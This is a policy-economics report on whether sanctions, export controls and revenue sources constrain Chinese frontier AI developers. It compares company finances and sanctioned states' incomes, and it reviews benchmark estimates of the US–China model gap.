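The outbound rules were intended to keep more than money from Chinese developers. The executive order behind them also addressed the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investment and help companies succeed, according to the Treasury's proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* describes a similar concern in Congress about the transfer of American technology and know-how. An experienced venture investor may help a start-up hire engineers, find its first customers and attract other investors. Chinese developers can replace American money with Chinese money, but they may not get the same contacts.

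This argument better explains the exception for listed shares. A pension fund with a small stake in Z.ai gives it money but no advice, whereas an investor that can appoint a director may give it both. The Treasury exempts the first kind of investor but not the second. The argument also explains the ban on directing foreign deals, since an American partner at a Chinese fund can pass on know-how without investing any American money.

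DeepSeek is the best evidence that these benefits don't matter much. It trained R1 without any venture investors, and its later backers have useful contacts too. Tencent, for example, runs WeChat, which has an enormous base of potential users. For developers that already employ some of the best AI researchers in China, American investors' advice is probably worth much less than their money, which is easy to replace.

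The argument is stronger for young companies, whose survival can depend on an investor's reputation and contacts. One could test it by comparing Chinese AI start-ups that had American venture investors before 2025 with similar ones that had only Chinese backers. If the first group hired better researchers or released better models with the same funding, the rules may be denying new developers something that state funds cannot supply.

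## Can sales and profits from other businesses pay for frontier AI?

ByteDance and Tencent earn enough from their other businesses to pay for frontier AI development, and would probably still earn enough without any Western income. Independent Chinese developers earn far too little from sales to pay for it, with or without Western customers, and rely mostly on investors' money. Closing Western markets to Chinese AI would therefore do little to stop either kind of company at present. The US government considered steps toward this in July 2026, but so far it has only restricted what its own agencies may use.

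### What a year at the frontier costs

The filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing shows that most of its compute spending goes on development. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, more than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that $2.38 billion of the half-year total went on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and the company's own use of its models. At that rate, research compute costs about $12 billion a year, before salaries.

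Costs have risen quickly since June. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss imply total costs of $17 billion for the first half of the year. The figures in Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* imply that Anthropic's costs were higher than that in the third quarter alone. OpenAI's revenue of $10 billion and adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion imply costs of $20.9 billion that quarter. At that pace, Anthropic's costs would be about $70 billion a year and OpenAI's about $84 billion, including the costs of sales and serving customers.

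Anthropic's sales nearly cover its operating costs. It had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). OpenAI's revenue, however, covers a little under half of its costs.

Staying a step behind the frontier costs far less than leading it. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $297 million and about $315 million respectively on research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, each spends roughly $600 million a year, a twentieth of what Anthropic spends on research compute, even though their figures include salaries. Part of the saving comes from building on published methods and, if American accusations of distillation are right, from training on American models' answers. But keeping up is becoming more expensive, and MiniMax's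 R&D spending more than doubled in a year.

### Sales in China and abroad

MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of $116.6 million for the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Customers outside mainland China paid $70.8 million of this, or 61 percent, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026). Mainland customers paid $45.7 million, but that figure had grown more than fivefold in a year, while foreign revenue had roughly tripled.

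Very little of this money was available for development, because most of it went to serving customers. MiniMax's gross profit was $20.8 million, 7 percent of its R&D spending. If foreign sales earned the average margin, they contributed about $12.6 million of that profit, enough to pay for eight days of R&D.

Foreign sales could soon matter more. By August, MiniMax's annual recurring revenue had reached $800 million, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). MiniMax keeps 18 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving customers. At that margin, $800 million of sales would cover about a quarter of its R&D. If MiniMax kept 85 cents, as Anthropic does, the same sales would pay for all its R&D at the rate of early 2026.

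Chinese developers would struggle to reach such a margin, because many foreign customers choose them for their low prices. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology*, an article in a Chinese state magazine (李, 2026), reports that the San Francisco start-up Lindy.ai cut its model costs by 90 percent by switching from Claude to DeepSeek's V4. A Chinese model that takes over a customer's work may therefore bring in only a tenth of what the American provider earned from it. The three most used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese in October 2026, but their share of customers' spending was probably much smaller than their share of use.

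AI products are widely used in China, but their profits are uncertain. Tencent's AI agent WorkBuddy has more than 10 million daily users, and the company's cloud revenue grew 35 percent in a year. But HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落* (2026) reports that analysts asked in November when AI products would become profitable, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, answered that nobody knows.

### Why much foreign use earns nothing

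An American company that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own servers, paying for the chips and electricity, or on servers rented from an American cloud company. The model's developer gets nothing unless its licence demands a fee or the cloud company has agreed to share its revenue. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out that once the weights are public, the developer cannot limit their use on other people's servers.

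Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, according to a report carried by Hindustan Times. Alibaba may earn nothing from this, depending on its agreements with those providers. If it has no such agreements, banning Airbnb from using Qwen would cost Airbnb money without reducing Alibaba's income.

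Some developers sell through American hosts. Z.ai offers its models on Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The fees developers earn this way are hard to measure because they rarely report them separately. MiniMax divides its revenue into apps and "open platform" services for developers and businesses. Any hosting fees are presumably part of the second category, so they were at most the $73.9 million it brought in during the first half of 2026.

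Developers give models away to win users. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that openness has brought Chinese companies trust and worldwide adoption "at the cost of revenue". Some of those users may later pay for the developer's own service, so a ban on free use could reduce developers' income.

### State purchases and subsidies

Chinese government bodies and state-owned companies buy AI services, and several Chinese cities give developers vouchers towards the cost of rented compute. MiniMax's accounts do not separate government customers from others, so it is hard to tell how much this support is worth to a typical developer.

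It is easier to estimate what the state could afford. Z.ai's and MiniMax's combined R&D would cost about 8 billion yuan a year, less than 3 percent of the 344 billion yuan in China's third chip fund. Matching Anthropic's research compute at its early 2026 rate would cost about 79 billion yuan a year, which would exhaust a fund of that size in a little over four years. Beijing could therefore easily fund several developers working a step behind the frontier, but funding even one at the frontier would be a major national programme.

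### Profits from advertising, games and shopping

ByteDance could pay for such a programme from its own profits. The company, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, earned a net profit of $20 billion on revenue of $120 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Raffaele Huang's *TikTok parent’s revenue grows as AI spending pressures profits*. That profit, which already accounts for ByteDance's existing AI expenses, is more than three times what Anthropic spent on research compute over the same months.

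Those expenses are already large. ByteDance's profit fell from 21 percent of revenue in 2025 to 16.7 percent in the first half of 2026. If it had stayed at 21 percent, the company would have earned about $5 billion more. ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) relays a report by The Information that attributes the decline mainly to AI spending.

Companies spread the cost of data centre equipment over several years, so much of this spending does not reduce profit straight away. In May, ByteDance raised its 2026 capital spending plan by at least 25 percent and gave Chinese chips a larger share of it (Feng, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, 2026). It later considered spending as much as $70 billion, more than double the 2025 total (The Straits Times, *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026*, 2026). That would exceed a year's profit, but ByteDance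 can borrow cheaply because its other businesses earn so much. It asked banks for $20 billion and got commitments for $29.6 billion. Two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase, coordinated the loan, so blocking sanctions on ByteDance would make borrowing on this scale much harder.

Tencent made a net profit of 63.6 billion yuan ($9.5 billion) in the third quarter and spent 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion) on capital equipment, 54 percent more than in the previous quarter. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) also reports that the company's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan, but would have been positive without advance payments for compute. Tencent expects its capital spending to stay near this level through 2027, which would be about $49 billion a year. Alibaba has also turned to the stock market and was reportedly seeking about $10 billion for AI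 infrastructure in September.

These totals include data centres used to recommend videos, place advertisements or serve cloud customers, so they overstate spending on frontier models. They do show that money is not Tencent's main constraint. At the peak of its spending, the company told analysts that US chip restrictions would make its next model take longer to train.

### What remains without Western income

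A simple test is to subtract all of a company's foreign income and compare the remainder with the cost of development. The table applies this test to MiniMax and ByteDance, using figures for the first half of 2026. It treats all of MiniMax's revenue from outside mainland China and all of ByteDance's overseas revenue as Western, which overstates the loss, and assumes that foreign sales earn each company's average margin. Profit means gross profit, before R&D, for MiniMax and net profit for ByteDance.

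| First half of 2026 | MiniMax | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $117 million | $120 billion |
| Foreign revenue removed | $71 million | $36 billion |
| Profit before the cut | $21 million | $20 billion |
| Profit after the cut | $8 million | $14 billion |
| Share of MiniMax's R&D budget ($0.3 billion) | 3 percent | 47 times |
| Share of Anthropic's research compute ($5.9 billion) | 0.1 percent | 2.4 times |

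MiniMax's sales do not cover its R&D even with its foreign customers, and losing them would only slightly widen the gap. The company had $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June and raised about $2 billion more in July. If it kept losing money at the adjusted rate of the first half, those funds would last about 5.7 years with foreign sales and 5.5 years without them. In practice they will run out sooner, because spending is growing and $830 million of the July money came from convertible bonds that fall due in 2027.

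The loss could be even smaller when compute is scarce, because the chips that serve foreign customers could serve Chinese ones instead. Z.ai, for example, had more demand in 2026 than it could meet. But a cut would do more damage if it also frightened investors, who may value MiniMax mainly for its prospects abroad.

ByteDance does not publish its profit by region, so the $14 billion is uncertain. But the profit left without its foreign business would fall below Anthropic's spending on research compute only if that business had a profit margin above 39 percent, more than twice the company's average. Tencent depends less on foreign customers. Its international games brought in 18.9 billion yuan in the third quarter, about 9 percent of the company's revenue, though it has some other foreign sales.

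The price of compute could change this result. If ByteDance had to pay twice as much as Anthropic for the same computing power, Anthropic's half-year of research would cost ByteDance $11.9 billion, which it could still afford after the cut. At three times the price, the research would cost $17.8 billion. ByteDance could pay that from its full profit but not from the $14 billion left after the cut, so the loss of Western income would start to limit its research.

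The cost of staying at the frontier may also outgrow these profits. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, about two and a half times ByteDance's current annual profit. No Chinese company could pay for that from advertising or games alone. Under the present controls, however, a Chinese company would have trouble getting that many chips before it had trouble paying for them.

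### The American debate over Chinese models

In July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3 and US officials accused the company of distilling an American model, the Trump administration debated much stronger measures. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them.

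These options would have affected the developers' income very differently. Blocking sanctions would have stopped almost all American payments to them, while adding them to the Entity List would not by itself have stopped any. A cloud ban would have ended sales through hosts such as Amazon, but developers could still have sold access directly. It is less clear how any of these options would have affected an American company that had already downloaded a model without paying its developer.

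American AI companies disagreed about the proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, pressed for restrictions on national security grounds, according to the New York Times report. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against them, arguing that open models speed up innovation and cyber defence. An association representing 179 technology founders and companies also warned the White House in a letter that broad restrictions would raise start-ups' costs. The administration backed off and turned to making American models more competitive.

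On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, and other companies' tools built on them, and to remove both from their systems. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The department published the order only in October. It probably cost DeepSeek little, because the Commerce Department, the Navy and several states had already banned DeepSeek from government devices, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The order also covers only one developer, and Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using a model from Alibaba.

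In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder plan for private companies, which would require businesses such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters could not establish whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairs were already investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI, and one of them welcomed the plan.

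A disclosure rule might embarrass some companies into switching away from Chinese models. But companies that run downloaded models on American servers may pay the Chinese developer nothing, so losing them would reduce its influence more than its income. On 27 November, Holland & Knight still described the plan as something the administration was "reportedly" considering, and no restriction on private companies' use of Chinese models seems to have followed by early December.

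### Beijing's own limits on foreign access

China may also restrict some of this trade. In July, the Commerce Ministry led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The talks covered both closed and open models, and broad limits would have reduced developers' foreign sales.

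The draft rules that Beijing published on 16 October are narrower. They would require a licence to export a large model's weights, source code and other core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold and only four had reached the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count.

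The draft's effect on income depends on how a developer sells. Foreigners could still pay to use a model that runs in China, because the draft doesn't cover such services, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Installing a covered model in a foreign data centre would count as an export. A Chinese company that owned the data centre could get a licence automatically, but one that sold through Amazon might have to wait for approval.

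The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and the Commerce Ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft was not yet final in mid-November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day it came out.

If Beijing restricted new open-weight releases, some developers might earn more abroad. Foreign companies that now run Chinese models without paying would have to buy access from the developer or switch to another model. But many Western businesses would not send their data to servers in China, and the Department of Homeland Security cited the risk of doing so when it removed DeepSeek. To keep these customers, a Chinese developer would need data centres outside China, and the US rule of November 2026 makes it hard to equip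 them with advanced American chips.

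## What income has survived heavier sanctions?

Huawei, North Korea, Russia and Iran have all kept large incomes under sanctions stricter than those on most Chinese AI developers. Huawei now spends more on research than it did before US sanctions, and North Korean hackers stole more in 2026 than in the previous nine years combined. Turning such money into advanced chips has been much harder. Only Huawei has done it on a large scale, and it relied on a Chinese chip industry, foreign machines and several years of work.

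### Huawei: falling and recovering

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. A year later it extended the foreign direct product rule to the company, which stopped TSMC from lawfully making Huawei's processors. Both measures restricted Huawei's inputs but did not directly restrict its income.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 59 |
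| 2019 | 859 | 63 |
| 2020 | 891 | 65 |
| 2021 | 637 | 114 |
| 2022 | 642 | 36 |
| 2023 | 704 | 87 |
| 2024 | 862 | 63 |
| 2025 | 881 | 68 |

The figures come from Huawei's *Annual Report 2021* and *Annual Report 2024* and, for 2025, from Huawei (2026). Huawei's revenue grew through 2020 and then fell by 29 percent. Some of that fall came from selling the Honor phone business, but Huawei sold Honor because of the sanctions. A phone maker without processors soon has fewer phones to sell, so the controls on inputs also cut income. AI developers face the same problem when they have too few chips to serve customers.

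Huawei's profits are a poor guide to how its business was doing. RCR Wireless' *Huawei’s revenues surge 22.4% y-o-y in 2024* (2025) attributes part of the 2023 profit to the sale of Honor. That sale probably also explains the record profit of 2021.

Research spending is more informative. Huawei spent 142.7 billion yuan on R&D in 2021, more than in any of the previous nine years, even though its revenue had just fallen sharply. The figure reached 179.7 billion in 2024, according to TechNode (2025), and 192.3 billion ($28.9 billion) in 2025. Borrowing helped fund this spending. Huawei had about 370 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of both 2019 and 2024, but its debts grew from 112 billion to 265 billion over that period.

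Huawei survived mainly on sales in China, which brought in 616 billion yuan in 2025, about 70 percent of its revenue and more than three times its R&D budget, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*. Phones drove much of the recovery. Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak* cites an estimate that Huawei shipped over 45 million in 2024, at least 25 percent more than a year earlier, although low chip yields still held the company back. Huawei also kept some Western income, since Qualcomm and HP are among the companies that pay for its patents, according to Ma (2026), *Huawei’s Patent Licensing Revenue Hits $6.9 Billion as R&D Builds Self-reliance*.

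State support for Huawei is most visible in who bought from it. A government consortium bought Honor, and Beijing has since kept most American AI chips out of China. Brookings notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent would rather not depend on Huawei, because it competes with them in cloud computing and AI. Beijing's import policy gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

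Huawei's spending is starting to strain its finances. In the first half of 2026 it raised R&D spending by 25 percent to 121.4 billion yuan, while its profit fell by 36 percent. Business Day's *Huawei’s first-half profit drops 36% on rising costs* (2026) reports that its operations used 39.9 billion yuan of cash, after generating 31.2 billion a year earlier, and that inventories had grown by 42 percent since December. Huawei can afford to use cash at this rate for a while, but probably not for many years.

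### North Korea: billions from theft

North Korea is under far heavier sanctions. The UN Security Council bans much of its trade, and in 2017 it told every member state to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

Cryptocurrency theft has become North Korea's largest known source of illicit income. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, puts the total at $12.8 billion since 2017, including $7.4 billion in 2026. A single theft from the exchange Binance in late October accounted for more than $6 billion of that. The FBI blames North Korea for the Binance theft, although Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026) reports that President Trump doubted that North Korea was responsible.

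North Korea will not be able to spend all of it. By 23 November the US government had helped to freeze, seize or return over $2.9 billion of the Binance money, according to Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. That leaves at most $4.5 billion for 2026. The total for 2025 is probably a better guide to normal income. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that North Korea stole $2.02 billion that year, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea likely stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency last year* (2026) reports that a US official gave a similar figure and called it conservative.

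Overseas workers bring in less, and the estimates are hard to reconcile. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* says IT workers alone brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), by the MSMT, a monitoring team of eleven governments, estimates that all overseas labour brought in $450 million to $800 million in 2025. US officials count at most 1,800 IT workers in China and Russia. Even if each earned $10,000 a month, the top rate the monitoring team cites, they would bring in only $216 million a year. The Treasury's figure must therefore include many workers elsewhere or money from other sources, such as extortion, or it is too high.

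Most of the labourers are in China (20,000 to 70,000) and Russia (15,000 to 30,000), so those two governments can keep most of this income flowing by not enforcing the ban.

Officials say the stolen money goes partly to nuclear weapons and missiles. These programmes show how much a poor state can build under sanctions, but theft did not pay for their early stages, because North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. The programmes are also weak evidence about AI. North Korea has no known developer near the frontier, which may reflect its priorities as much as any difficulty in buying chips.

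### Russia: oil money and old chips

Russia is a better test, because its developers say openly that they want more chips. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned sales of advanced chips to Russia and imposed blocking sanctions on Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat models. The G7 countries also capped the price of Russian crude, initially at $60 a barrel, by forbidding their shippers and insurers to handle oil sold for more.

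World prices have since affected Russia's income more than the cap has. The federal budget's oil and gas income fell from 10.3 trillion roubles in the first eleven months of 2024 to 8.0 trillion in the same months of 2025, according to TASS's *Russia's oil and gas revenues down 33.87% in November* (2025). Forbes Ukraine's *Reuters* (2025) reports that the average taxable price dropped from $68.3 to $57.3 a barrel while the rouble strengthened. Together these cut the price in roubles by 26 percent, enough to explain the whole decline. New US sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil widened Indian refiners' discount from about $3 a barrel to $7, but only late in the year.

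Then fighting in the Persian Gulf pushed oil prices up. Kommersant reports that the taxable price averaged $101.5 in October 2026, and that November's oil and gas income was 45 percent higher than a year earlier. Income for January to November was 7.21 trillion roubles, or about $88 billion at the exchange rate in SANA's *ارتفاع إيرادات روسيا من النفط والغاز 45 بالمئة خلال تشرين الثاني الماضي* (2026). That was still 10 percent less than in 2025, because oil had been cheap before the fighting began.

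Russian AI developers have not been able to turn this wealth into computing power. In late November, Reuters reported that Russian supercomputers run on outdated processors and that the country makes no advanced chips. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in September that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones. He blamed limited computing power and claimed that Russia was not behind in any other respect, according to Kommersant. He also expected the gap to persist because, he said, success now depends on running many experiments in parallel, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported. A senior AI manager at Yandex, the country's largest internet company, agreed with Gref that developing AI in Russia is now hard, according to the business broadcaster BFM.

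Gref has an interest in blaming hardware instead of his own staff. A six-month lag also seems short for a country with so few modern chips. Access to Chinese open-weight models and published methods may partly explain the short lag, or the estimate may be generous. Users of Russian cloud platforms increased their use of foreign models several-fold in 2026, moving mainly to Chinese ones such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which suggests that they rate Russian models less highly than Gref does.

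Sberbank does not appear to be short of money. It expects to earn about 500 billion roubles ($6 billion) from AI in 2026, according to Nezavisimaya Gazeta's *Сбер на искусственном интеллекте в этом году заработает около 500 миллиардов рублей* (2026), though this figure probably includes cost savings and better lending as well as sales. In January it paid $356 million for 41.9 percent of Element, Russia's largest electronics producer. But Element mostly serves defence and industry, and Russia's most advanced chipmaking plans are for 65-nanometre technology by 2030, about 25 years behind the leading edge.

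China is the remaining source of chips, but Sberbank would have to compete for Huawei's with ByteDance, which has ordered $5.6 billion of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. As of May, Sberbank was not using any Chinese chips. Another sanctioned bank, VTB, is building a computing cluster inside China because testing and supplying equipment in Russia is difficult, according to RB.ru's *Греф заявил о планах Сбера перейти на китайские чипы для GigaChat* (2026).

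Even the Western chips that reach Russia cost buyers more than the purchase price. Without the manufacturer's support, one breakdown can mean replacing a whole system, so careful buyers need spares.

### Iran: one large customer

Iran's oil exports show that blocking sanctions can do little when a large buyer ignores them. The United States restored its sanctions on Iranian oil in 2018 and threatened foreign buyers with penalties. Exports collapsed, but by 2024 they had recovered to around 1.5 million barrels a day, nearly all going to China. At an assumed $60 a barrel, that is about $33 billion a year. The main buyers are small independent refineries that do little business with the United States, so they have little to lose from its penalties.

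Iran receives much of this money in yuan, which is most useful for buying Chinese goods. Iran could in principle buy Chinese AI chips, but it would have to wait for them, as Sberbank does. The estimate predates the fighting in the Gulf, which may have changed the price and the volume.

### Compared with the bill for frontier AI

The table compares these sums with two yearly budgets. MiniMax and Z.ai each spend about $0.6 billion a year on R&D to stay just behind the frontier. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending on research computing at a rate of about $12 billion a year.

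| Income or spending | Amount | Compared with $0.6 billion | Compared with $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian oil and gas budget income, January to November 2026 | $88 billion | 147 times | 7.3 times |
| Iranian oil sales, at 1.5 million barrels a day | $33 billion | 55 times | 2.7 times |
| Huawei's R&D, 2025 | $28.9 billion | 48 times | 2.4 times |
| North Korean crypto theft, 2026, less frozen funds | $4.5 billion | 7.5 times | 38 percent |
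| North Korean crypto theft, 2025 | $2.0 billion | 3.4 times | 17 percent |
| North Korean IT workers, 2024 | $0.8 billion | 1.3 times | 7 percent |

None of the four could spend all of this income on AI. Russia is paying for a war, and Huawei's research also covers phones, cars and telecoms networks. But if North Korea could buy what AI developers buy, even its ordinary income from theft would cover the budgets of three developers like Z.ai, though not the budget of one like Anthropic.

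### Could a covert developer raise enough?

A secret developer with no state behind it would have far less money. If North Korea accounts for 85 percent of the value of crypto thefts in 2026, as TRM Labs estimates, all other thieves together took about $1.3 billion. Asia News Network's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2 billion in 2025* (2025) gives a worldwide total of $3.4 billion for 2025, which leaves a similar amount, about $1.4 billion, for everyone except North Korea. A group that took a tenth of the $1.3 billion would have $130 million, about a fifth of what Z.ai spends on R&D in a year.

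At October's price in mainland China, $130 million would buy about 1,160 H200s. They would need less than 2 megawatts of electricity, so the site would be fairly easy to hide. The group could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in a little over three months, but that would waste money because it could download V3 or a better model for free. It would get more out of the chips by adapting an open-weight model to its own purposes.

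Larger sums are more likely to come from a rich backer than from crime. Profits from its founder's hedge fund supported DeepSeek for years, and a few private fortunes could cover $600 million a year. Keeping such a project secret would be harder than paying for it, since it would need hundreds of skilled staff and thousands of chips. A frontier developer's budget seems out of reach for any covert group, because the research computing alone would cost about nine times what all crypto thieves outside North Korea stole in 2026.

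### Why Huawei could turn money into chips

In the budget identity, Russia has a large M and a very small Q. It collected about three times as much budget revenue from oil and gas in eleven months as Huawei spent on R&D in all of 2025. Yet Huawei will make an estimated 1.5 million AI chips this year, while Sberbank still hopes to buy some.

Huawei is the best example of money replacing a blocked supply. It hired thousands of people, paid for new designs and, four years after the first sanctions, sold a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor. Its income funded this effort, but it also depended on SMIC's foreign machines, dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Gaps in the controls and an existing Chinese industry made the effort possible.

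Russia has no such industry, and building one would take decades at the pace of its current plans. The state may never have tried seriously, because the war comes first, but Sberbank has tried to buy what it needs and has not found a seller.

Huawei is therefore a worrying precedent for controls on China, but a much weaker precedent for controls on anyone else. A Chinese developer can buy Huawei's chips instead of repeating what Huawei did, though Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

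### A fixed target and a moving one

The comparison with weapons fails when time is taken into account. A nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms of plutonium, however many bombs other countries build. A state that can produce a tenth of that amount each year will have enough after ten years, so it can still get a bomb by waiting, even if sanctions slow its production.

Frontier AI needs more computing power every year. Suppose a developer adds a constant amount of compute, q, each year and never has to replace any. Let R be what a frontier developer needs today, and let that requirement grow 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds that worldwide sales of AI computing power have grown. After t years the sanctioned developer has this share of what it needs:

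share = (q / R) × t × 2.5^(−t)

The share peaks after about 13 months (t = 1 / ln 2.5) and then falls. If q is a tenth of R, the share peaks at about 4 percent of the requirement and drops to about 0.01 percent after ten years. To reach the frontier at all, the developer would have to add about 2.5 times today's requirement every year.

The example understates what a developer with a steady income could do, because better chips let the same money buy more computing power over time. Growth at the frontier could also slow. Still, an income that was enough to build a bomb slowly would leave an AI developer further behind each year, unless the income grew about as fast as costs at the frontier.

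That is only true if the developer wants to match the frontier. If it wants a model that can do a particular task, such as finding flaws in widely used software, its target is fixed and probably gets cheaper to reach as methods improve and stronger open-weight models come out. Sanctions delay that developer even less than they delayed North Korea's bomb.

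## How much have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

In most tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones, and the gap had probably widened by late November. The controls are only one cause, because American developers also have more money and Chinese developers learn from American models. A rough calculation suggests that the chip controls had slowed China by about five months by mid-2026, but the true delay could be much longer or shorter.

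### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched American models that were only two months old.

The two disagree mainly because they used different tests. On three sets of competition math problems, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 did only slightly better. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Private tests are usually a better guide, because developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in training data. CAISI also committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on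 which V4 did badly.

To turn scores into months, CAISI borrows a method for grading exams. It gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and finds the values that best fit the results if

probability of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The gap in months is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times V4's.

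The Decoder read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. CAISI itself says only that the American lead tends to be about eight months. Both can be right, because a constant lead in months becomes a larger gap in points when models on both sides improve faster.

Several other groups have measured the gap. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later Chinese model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers hacking. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Tom's Hardware reports a newer Epoch AI comparison in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

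| Tester | Models | What the test covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Five fields, with some private tests | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Four fields, with some private tests | 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Overall capability | 6 to 7 months |
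| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | Many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight models to September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |

CAISI's two results do not prove that China gained two months between April and June, because the second assessment reported no results for ARC-AGI-2. V4 had scored 46 percent on that set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79 percent for GPT-5.5.

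UK AISI's results are better evidence that the gap narrowed, at least in hacking. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks, which require planning many steps.

The two smallest figures in the table compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. Because the leading open models are Chinese, the figures still suggest that Chinese developers were catching up in the first eight months of 2026. However, Mozilla promotes open models, and its data stop on 1 September.

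Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did much better on some tests than on others. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking and does not estimate the gap with American models in months. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

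### The gap in autumn 2026

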